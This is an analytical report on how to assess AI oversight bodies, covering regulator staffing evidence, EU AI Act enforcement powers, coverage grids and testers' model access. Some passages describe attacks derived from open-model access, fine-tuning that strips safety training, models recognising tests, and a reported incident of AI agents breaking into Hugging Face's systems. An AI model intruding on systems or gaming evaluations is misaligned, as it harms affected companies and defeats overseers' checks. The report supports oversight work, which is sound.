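More inspections had much less effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants. Those plants complied only slightly better than the others. Because the researchers controlled the change, this is a more reliable test than either banking study.

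The researchers attribute this to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on suspected offenders. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the staff expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The extra visits were random and found fewer of the extreme violators than the visits staff chose. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* adds that the regulator typically punished these extreme violators and often knew about them already.

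Suppose 10 plants out of 100 pollute badly enough to be punished, and the regulator already visits 8 of them. If it adds 20 random visits, about two will be to the 10 worst plants, and probably both will be to plants it already visits. The other 18 will go to plants that don't pollute badly enough to be punished, so the extra inspections will hardly change the chance of punishment.

Duflo and colleagues modelled the regulator's decisions mathematically to estimate the value of its judgement. In their simulations, inspections that its staff chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. The staff had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so their choices were far from perfect. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

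An AI oversight body with a larger budget could make the same mistake. If it already tests whether each flagship model can help with cyberattacks, a second round of similar tests may add little. New staff could find out more by examining a model that a developer uses only internally, or by checking what changed after the first test. An assessor should therefore ask who chooses the body's targets and what information they have when they choose.

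### When the company does the checking

Regulators often stretch a small staff by letting the industry do part of the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to do much of the certification on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role around the time of the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. The FAA office overseeing them had roughly 45 staff, or one for every 33 of these employees.

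Both crashes involved flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reviewed the certification and concluded that the FAA had not known enough about how the software worked and had been too little involved to assess Boeing's plans independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without fully updating the documents the FAA relied on. In 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient.

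The ratio of one to 33 does not prove that too few staff caused the failure, though it does make the office look overwhelmed. Ten more people reading the same outdated documents could have missed the same change. The FAA lacked an independent way to learn that the design had changed, and enough involvement to see why it mattered. Delegation risks leaving the regulator with less of both, because the expertise and the information stay with the company.

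Delegation can also fail when the checkers work for an outside firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), another study in Gujarat, examined a system in which plants hired and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

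The checks improved here because the auditors' incentives changed. Adding more auditors under the old system would mostly have produced more false reports. If an AI oversight body relies on tests by developers or contractors they pay, the assessor should record how much of the testing these groups do and how often the body repeats their tests. Fifty reviewed test reports are weak evidence of reach if the body has never rerun a test.

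### What nine auditing regimes suggest for AI

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked how many public staff AI auditing would need. They examined eight American auditing regimes, from aircraft certification to the approval of radio devices, and the EU's audits of large online platforms. They scored each regime on criticality, which combines the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. They also recorded how much a few companies dominated each market.

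Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high, as in aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts. Stein and colleagues inferred that public bodies should take a direct part in the most sensitive AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit a developer's management and run simpler tests that need only the model's answers.

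For the staff estimate, they divided the number of public auditing staff in each American regime by the revenue of a related industry. They then scaled the result to an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion in 2024. The table shows five of the regimes.

| Regime | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to AI in 2024 | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
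| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | about 40 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
| Aviation | about 1,800 | 29 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Medical devices | about 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 14 | 250–400 | If there is suspicion |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | under 30 | Limited |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction such as the US could need hundreds of staff if AI proves highly critical and the market stays concentrated. That seems reasonable as an order of magnitude, but the three regimes with access on demand differ by a factor of about ten. Much of the difference depends on which revenue they chose. For aviation they used sales of commercial aircraft, about $63 billion. For nuclear cybersecurity they used only the market for protecting the plants, about $0.36 billion, which makes 36 employees look like a very large number. (Those two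 figures would in fact give 100 staff per $1 billion, more than the 67 they used.)

Revenue is also a doubtful measure of how much auditing AI needs. If the industry grew from $25 billion to $100 billion, the estimated number of staff needed would quadruple, even if the companies and the number of models stayed the same. Stein and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and called their estimates rough. For some regimes, they had to guess how many people did auditing. For aviation, for example, they assumed that certification staff were divided equally among six tasks.

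They made a second estimate by asking eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit organisations how much work it would take to audit one model. If risks proved high, the experts expected each of the four most demanding kinds of test to need 10 to 100 people for a month within one to three years. These tests were attacks by specialists, long attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, studies of people using the model, and studies of its effects on society. Even the lower figures add up to 40 person-months, or about 150 staff-weeks if people work 44 weeks a year. The earlier calculation for the EU's AI safety unit gave about 20 staff-weeks per release.

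Applying all four tests to 48 releases a year would take about 270 people spending 60 per cent of their time on it. So the second method also gives an estimate of hundreds of staff, without using revenue. But few releases would need every test, and developers or private auditors could do part of the work. The estimates also date from the first half of 2024, and better testing software could lower them. An assessor could use 150 staff-weeks as a provisional figure for a very thorough audit, and replace it once a body publishes how long its own audits take.

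None of this tests whether the existing regimes work. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they described how regulators divide the work and assumed that a good match between auditor and industry makes for good oversight. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA missed the fault in the 737 MAX. An AI regulator that matched the FAA's staffing would not necessarily do better.

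### How far the evidence applies to AI

Resources look necessary for oversight, and in securities regulation they predicted outcomes better than formal powers did. They don't guarantee results, because staff also need good information, sensible targets and the authority to act. For example, supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had identified serious problems before it collapsed in 2023 but had not got them fixed. Applying this evidence to AI is harder still, because four differences between AI oversight and these fields could change the size or even the direction of the effect of resources.

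There are so few frontier developers that an oversight body can consider all of them, whereas a pollution regulator may have to guess which of several hundred plants is the dirtiest. The body still has to choose which models or stages of development to examine within each company. The small number of developers also makes it harder to learn from experience. Kandrac and Schlusche could compare hundreds of thrifts, but researchers studying ten AI developers could easily mistake one company's change of strategy for the effect of supervision.

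AI companies also release models quickly. The extra examiners who arrived in 1986 could still find bad loans from 1984 on the thrifts' books. If an AI oversight body is understaffed for two years, developers may have replaced the models it missed several times over by the time it recovers. It could still read old records and test any models that companies had kept, but users would already have faced the risk. The thrift district could borrow 250 trained people from elsewhere, but few governments could find that many experienced AI testers at short notice. Temporary vacancies may therefore do more harm in AI oversight than in bank supervision.

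The value of extra staff is harder to predict in AI oversight because the tests aren't settled. A pollution inspector measures emissions and compares them with a legal limit, but AI testers often have to develop the test first and then decide what result would be worrying. Some of a new body's staff-weeks will therefore go into research that produces no finding about any developer. That research could make later staff much more productive, or it could produce tests that stop being useful after the next release. The studies of mature regulators provide little evidence on which is more likely.

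The most important difference between these regulators and AI oversight bodies is access. Bank supervisors and factory inspectors had a legal right to enter, so the studies measured what more staff or more visits achieved when access was already guaranteed. Much testing of frontier models depends on the developer's consent. Better testers may persuade companies to share more, because companies find the results useful, and hiring could then improve access as well as capacity. But if a company will show only a finished model for a few days, adding staff will soon stop helping.

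An assessor can test these possibilities when a body gets more money. Suppose a testing centre doubles its technical staff. Before the new staff start, the assessor records how many models the centre tested in the past year, how long it had with each, how many it chose itself and how many of its tests were new. A year later, the assessor collects the same figures. If the centre tested more models but still saw only what companies offered, staffing was not the main constraint on what it could learn, and hiring more people is unlikely to help much until its access improves.

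## Map legal powers instead of counting agencies and laws

A testing team's access depends first on whether the law requires a developer to deal with the team. Published lists of AI agencies and laws are a poor guide to this because they count a statute backed by fines and a ministry's advice on using chatbots as one item each.

### What a count of institutions hides

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU as a whole. None is home to a frontier developer, which the researchers defined as a company that has trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below that threshold. The study therefore leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

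Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, using the same search terms everywhere. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, which they split into individual provisions and sorted into four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models; prohibiting uses and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded its legal force, whom it addresses and when it applies. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding, so readers can tell a gap in the law from a gap in the research. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

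Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. A simple count would therefore make most of them appear to govern general-purpose AI more fully than they do. Japan and Kenya had economy-wide instruments in all four areas, but none was binding.

The numbers fall fastest for evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions about testing or checking AI, six of them in binding law. Four of the six required someone to carry out an evaluation, and only two applied to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI Framework Act. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which gives the number of such duties outside the EU as zero. An assessor who needs to know about Korea can check Article 30 of the Korean act.

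The study also found that about four in five of the public bodies it mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Five of those nine had no enforcement powers: the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Canada, Germany, India and Australia. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on its findings. An index that gave one point for having such a body would score all eleven the same.

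This is a working paper, and some of its choices favour the EU. The researchers based their four areas partly on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They also left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished powers. They made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline produces more provisions than a short statute. The 22 per cent is therefore a share of sections, even though one binding article can matter more than many recommendations.

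A legal map can also understate a body's reach. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". One interview is thin evidence, but it suggests that guidance can have more force in practice than in law. Before marking an arrangement as voluntary, an assessor can ask what happened to the last company that declined.

### What the Commission can demand

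The AI Act gives its enforcement powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can get information, examine a model, require changes and impose fines, each under its own conditions.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The provider "shall supply" this information (European Commission, *Article 91*). The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a request. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint could lead to a request.

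The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can do this when the provider's information was not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, for example after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The second ground looks broad, because the alert is only an example. How much this ground limits the office will depend on how officials, and eventually judges, interpret it.

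*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access an evaluation can involve, including source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure that runs the model, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The European Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging that would record the testers' activity. Otherwise the provider could see which questions the testers ask and prepare its next model for them.

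The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but it must first consider their ownership, staff and funding, and any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. This check reduces the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable, though a recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

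*Article 93* has a gap that matters for frontier models. It gives the European Commission a general power to demand compliance only with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and providers' representatives in the EU. That power doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk, such as testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. To demand a particular safeguard against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern".

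Suppose a company's documents show that it skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Commission can fine the company for breaching Article 55, and it can restrict or withdraw the model if that is necessary and appropriate. If the Commission wants the company to add a filter and keep selling the model, it needs an evaluation or the company's agreement. An office without enough skilled testers would therefore find it hard to use this milder remedy, even though it has the legal power.

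### Fines and urgent measures

Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 15 per cent of its turnover. One with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

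The same maximum fine applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation. Otherwise, a company hiding a breach might prefer a small fine for withholding information to a large one for the breach itself. But the Commission can impose less than the maximum. If it usually imposed a tenth, the company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay €60 million, perhaps less than the cost of delaying a popular model.

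The Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings before fining it. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the Commission's file. Officials can request information and evaluate a model before formal proceedings begin, so they may be examining a provider even when no proceedings are open.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take urgent measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission can stop a provider from putting a model on the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to block a release, but a developer might challenge it in court. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set out procedures for evaluations and fines, and a court would have to decide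 whether they also authorise an emergency ban.

### Requests that a company can decline

News reports about a request for information often don't mention whether the company has to answer. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the AI Office can make some requests either as a simple request or by decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A company must answer a request made by decision and can also be liable if its answer is incomplete, but it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision.

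This choice applies when the AI Office supervises AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot. Requests about the underlying models fall under Article 91 instead, which has only one kind of request, and the provider must answer it. An assessor who reads that "simple requests are voluntary" and marks model developers' cooperation as voluntary would be applying the rule for products to models.

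The two sets of powers differ in other ways, even when the same company makes the model and the product.

| | General-purpose model | AI system under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Compulsory | Voluntary if simple, compulsory if by decision |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| Technical access | Up to the level of the provider's own employees | Access to the system, with explanations |
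| Inspection of premises | No specific power in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, for premises in the EU |
| Daily penalties for refusing to cooperate | None in Articles 91 to 93 | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

Commission officials can enter a developer's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot, and while there they can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give them no similar right when they are investigating the model behind the chatbot. Most leading developers also do their research outside the EU, where these inspections would not reach. The Commission therefore depends more on remote access and the threat of a fine when it investigates a model.

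### When the duties begin

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so an American or Chinese developer can owe the same duties as a French one. The case for applying the Act is much weaker if a company keeps a model out of the EU, although someone elsewhere could still use that model in a cyberattack that harms Europeans.

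Coverage also depends on when a model went on the market. Companies that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for that model. An assessor who marks a developer as covered in December 2026 could be right about its newest model but wrong about an older one that millions still use.

The Act's extra safety duties apply to models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Some duties start before release. According to a European Commission FAQ, providers have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office can therefore learn about a powerful model while it is still in training, if the company tells the truth.

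The Act's reach is less clear if the company never sells the model and only its own staff use it. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. A company could argue that everything it does with an unreleased model is research, including having it write code and run experiments for months.

The opposing argument is that research on a model is different from using the model to do the company's work. An internal model that writes the software for a commercial chatbot helps provide a service to customers, so the reason for exempting laboratory research no longer fits well. This argument is stronger for a model in daily use across the company than for one that a few researchers are still testing.

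The Act's recitals, or introductory notes, offer some support for each side. Recital 97 would exempt a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. Courts have had little chance to settle the question because the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026.

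The answer may also depend on whether the company plans to release the model. If it does, the duty to notify already applies during development, and the Commission has a good reason to ask about internal use. If it never plans to, the exemption is a stronger defence. A developer could also change its plans or claim to have changed them. Until there is a ruling, an assessor should mark internal use as disputed and work out the result with and without it covered.

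### Compulsory duties with voluntary details

A binding duty can lack detail. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them and to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is much more detailed, but signing it is voluntary. Christoph pointed out in May 2026 that Meta was the best-known large developer that hadn't signed.

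Signing the code helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but does not by itself prove it. A provider gets a legal presumption of compliance only by following an official European standard, and Schwab and colleagues found no such standard for general-purpose models. Meta therefore owes the same legal duties as the signatories, but has not promised to meet them in the way the code describes. The Commission has told companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information.

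Most other jurisdictions are even vaguer, naming a kind of test, such as a safety test, without stating what result would count as a failure. Only two documents in the sample mentioned tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. An assessor should therefore record the wording of a duty as well as its legal force, because a company could satisfy a compulsory duty such as "The developer must test the model" with a poor test.

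### Britain and the American states

The UK institute has no statutory powers, so it tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 provisions in British AI policy, one of the largest totals in their study, but none of them gives the institute statutory powers.

CAISI's five voluntary agreements give it contact with companies that the EU regulates from a distance, but companies can legally decline to sign. Without an agreement, the centre can still download and test any model whose weights are public, including many Chinese ones. Such testing is a useful substitute for cooperation, but it is possible only after release and reveals nothing about the developer's internal work.

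California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's safety duties but not California's law. Some of the law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This duty applies whether or not the model ever reaches the market, but the developer writes the summary, which provides much less than access to the model would. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion,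 that is 0.005 per cent of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 per cent.

New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so an assessment dated December 2026 should list it as a future power. The assessor should check each state's law for its start date, threshold and the authority that receives the information. Two states may require similar reports from the same company, which would double the number of laws without covering another developer.

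CAISI has none of these state powers. If California receives a developer's risk summary, CAISI learns of it only if the state or the company passes it on. An assessment of CAISI should therefore leave out the state laws or list them as a possible source of information, though an assessment of American government as a whole can include them.

The federal FRONTIER Act was still a proposal in December 2026, so it gave nobody any powers. Bills are easy to overcount because they often contain the strictest wording. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU and Korea, all the mandatory risk-assessment language in their sample was in unpassed bills. Chile's bill had been before its legislature since 2024, and local experts expected it to go no further in its existing form.

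### Build a coverage grid

A coverage grid records these powers in a form an assessor can check. Its rows are developers, and its columns are five stages: training, internal use, pre-release, release and post-release. Each cell shows whether the developer's dealings with the body are compulsory, voluntary or absent. The stages need separate columns because rules often start to apply late in a model's life. In the twenty-jurisdiction study, only 19 provisions on risk assessment applied specifically to the earlier stages, and 14 of those addressed a provider.

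The example below uses seven of the companies discussed earlier, and companies with the same marks share a row. A full assessment would base its list on current evidence about models and might well include more Chinese developers.

| Body and developers | Training | Internal use | Before release | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI, xAI | Compulsory | Disputed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
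| CAISSI: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | None | None | Voluntary | None | Voluntary |
| CAISSI: DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI | None | None | None | None | None |
| UK institute: any of the seven that agrees | None | None | Voluntary | None | Voluntary |

The EU row assumes that each company offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. The CAISI rows assume that all its agreements cover testing before and after release, as the original 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did. In the release column, "compulsory" means the body has some legal power to stop or restrict a release. EU law doesn't require developers to get approval for each new model.

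The marks show that a legal relationship exists, but not how much access it gives the oversight body. The EU's compulsory mark during training may mean a notification and some documents, while CAISSI's voluntary mark before release may mean that testers work with the model for weeks. The assessor should attach a note to each cell with the legal article or agreement, its date, and what the body can get from it. Otherwise, a reader might take the EU's mark as proof of closer contact.

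The cells for Chinese developers need a note on enforcement. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI fall under the same EU rules as OpenAI if they sell comparable models in the EU, but the Commission may find it harder to collect a fine from a company with few assets there. Withdrawing a model from the market also achieves less when the company has published its weights, because people who have already downloaded them can keep using the model. The powers in these cells are still compulsory in law, so these enforcement problems belong in the note and later in the evidence on follow-through.

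### Weight the developers by capability

A simple count of the "before release" column shows CAISSI covering four of the seven developers, or 57 per cent. This treats a company with one of the world's best models and a company a year behind as equally important. Weights can correct for that. Suppose the assessor gives three points each to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, two to Meta and xAI, and one to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These numbers are only for illustration. The seven companies have 15 points in total, and the four with agreements have 11:

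(3 + 3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 15 = 73 per cent

Another centre might have its four agreements with DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI and xAI. It would look the same as the first in a count of agreements and would also cover 57 per cent of the developers, but those four have only 6 of the 15 points, or 40 per cent.

The result can change quickly. If Moonshot AI released a model that matched the leaders and its weight rose to three, CAISSI's weighted coverage would fall from 73 to 65 per cent, even though no agreement had changed. If Anthropic instead ended its agreement, coverage would fall to 53 per cent. An assessor should therefore update the weights whenever a developer releases a major model.

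Benchmark scores can help rank the companies but are hard to turn into weights, because a model that scores 60 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30. A less capable model with public parameters may also do more harm than a more capable one behind good safeguards, because users can remove the public model's protections. The safest approach is to try several reasonable sets of weights and report the range. Including the unweighted figure would show readers how much of the result comes from the weights.

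The coverage score also needs adjusting if the body can't see a company's best model. Suppose one of the three leaders submits a model worth two points but uses a three-point model internally. CAISSI should then get credit for only two of that company's three points, which cuts its coverage to 10 out of 15, or 67 per cent. The body's credit should be based on the best model its agreement reaches, while the total should still count the company's best model overall.

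For the EU, the weights make no difference, since all seven developers have the same marks. The legal dispute over the research exemption matters much more, because the EU covers none of the seven at the internal stage if the exemption protects internal models, and all of them if it doesn't. Averaging the five columns would hide how much this matters, since the result would be high either way, at 80 or 100 per cent. If the most dangerous model is one that a company uses only internally, the dispute could decide whether the AI Office has any power over it.

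### Powers on paper and powers used

The most common mistake with a map like this is to assume that a body has used every power it holds. Nearly all of the EU's row is marked compulsory, but the marks show only what the Commission may do. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, which is evidence that it uses Article 91, but not that it uses Articles 92, 93 or 101. Each power needs its own record of when it became available, how many times the body has used it and when it was last used.

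Some delay is normal. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. The team that handled these cases was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases, so the AI Office could reasonably take longer.

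A power can also work without being formally used. The European Commission says it prefers to check compliance through technical discussions with developers, with formal powers in reserve if those discussions fail. A company may answer an informal question fully because it knows a compulsory request could follow, or vaguely because it doubts one will. The record would show zero formal requests in both cases.

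The assessor can tell them apart only with evidence from the discussions, such as the questions officials asked, the documents they received and how long the answers took. The grid therefore goes in the capacity entry for legal coverage, and the performance entry records a failure only where the body had a clear reason to act but did not.

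## Test access to models and the ability to judge them

A legal power or a signed agreement helps testers only once a developer gives them access to a model. Some testers get the same chatbot as any customer, while others get company laptops, training records and time with the researchers. News reports call both "testing the model". The assessor therefore has to find out what a body received for each model, and whether its staff could understand it.

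### What testers can get

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets them study and alter its inner workings, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model. The table lists what a public body might ask for under each kind.

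| What testers get | What they can find out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product answers the questions they try | Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it |
| Version without safeguards | What the underlying model can do | Whether the safeguards on the released version work |
| Reasoning traces (text the model generates before its answer) | Signs of a harmful plan, or that the model has recognised a test | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer |
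| Weights, or the ability to retrain the model | Rare failures, internal causes and abilities that training has suppressed | How the company uses the model |
| Training information | Whether a fault comes from the data or the method | How serious the fault is in the finished model |
| Internal documents | The company's own test results and reasons for its decisions | What nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Doubts, shortcuts and informal practices | Whether the account is accurate |

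Testers often need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Testers need Mythos to find out whether the model itself is dangerous, because Fable might seem harmless just because its safeguards work well. They also need Fable to test whether the public could get round those safeguards.

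Casper and colleagues argued that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones will cause trouble. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a behaviour never appears in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, that is 0.1 per cent, or up to 10,000 cases a day in a system that handles 10 million tasks a day. The true rate could be higher still if the trials do not resemble real use.

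Testers with access to a model's inner workings can use software to calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of trying inputs blindly. Researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. Testers who can retrain a model can also check for hidden abilities and see what thieves could do with stolen weights, since a small amount of further training on harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training.

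Inner access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a tester who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. Asking the chatbot questions can only turn up examples or fail to find any. With inner access, the tester can train a simple program on the model's internal activity to detect whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the program can't detect this, the model probably isn't using that information. The program may be too weak, though, and the researchers acknowledged that such methods were still imperfect.

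Documents and training records mostly save time and point to likely faults. They show which tests the company has already run and where it took shortcuts in training.

The paper reviews other research and doesn't measure how many more faults auditors find in a frontier model when they have deeper access. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for safety risks, so they had a professional interest in wider access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system. Querying provides evidence about that specific system, works whatever the model's internal design, and carries less risk of leaks. The two papers are compatible, since the second also discusses when auditors need more access. As a practical rule, assessors can assume that a body limited to queries can show that a fault exists but can rarely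 show that one doesn't.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers object that deeper access could leak their models or methods. A thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards, and a competitor could save months of work by learning how the developer trained it.

Casper and colleagues proposed three ways to protect against leaks. Testers can run their analyses on the company's servers and get the results back without access to copy the weights. They can also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Finally, contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. The researchers added that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than testers, because rivals regularly try to recruit them.

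Nguyen and colleagues warned that a public body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Keeping the weights on the developers' servers would reduce this risk, but the body's own findings could still show an attacker which model is most useful and how to get past its safeguards. This arrangement therefore answers the security objection better for one auditor at one company than for a public body that deals with all of them. Given the risk, a company can reasonably refuse to hand over a copy of its weights if it lets testers run the same analysis on its own machines, but refusing both limits what testers can learn.

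### Six measures of access

The share of major releases that a body tests before launch is the most useful single figure, but the assessor should calculate it separately for each developer. A body that tests every model from one company and none from another has an average of 50 per cent, which does not reflect its access to either company's models.

Days of access means the number of days from when testers get a working model until its release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers submit models to a new American body up to thirty days before release. The assessor should also ask which version testers had. If a company retrains its model three days before launch, ten days of access may include only three with the version customers get.

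The assessor can record depth of access by ticking off the rows in the table above instead of giving a single score. The assessor should also record who chose the tests, since a company that chooses them can avoid its model's weak points, and whether the body may publish its findings without the company's consent. If the body needs consent, its silence could mean that it found nothing or that the company refused.

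The remaining measure is whether testing includes models the company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was hoping to work inside AI companies when it wrote this, but its argument about timing holds regardless.

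### Tests before release in 2026

The British government's institute had early access to leading American models for most of 2026, then lost some of it in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model.

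| Model and release in 2026 | UK institute before release | Basis | CAISSI before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Probably | FT called Mythos 5.1 the first exclusion | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Probably | FT called Mythos 5.1 the first exclusion | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No | FT report | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement | Unknown |
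| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Reportedly no | Press reports | Unknown |

The Cabinet Office statement on Astra appeared in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. System cards, the technical reports developers publish with their models, are the first place to look for the missing answers and the number of days testers had.

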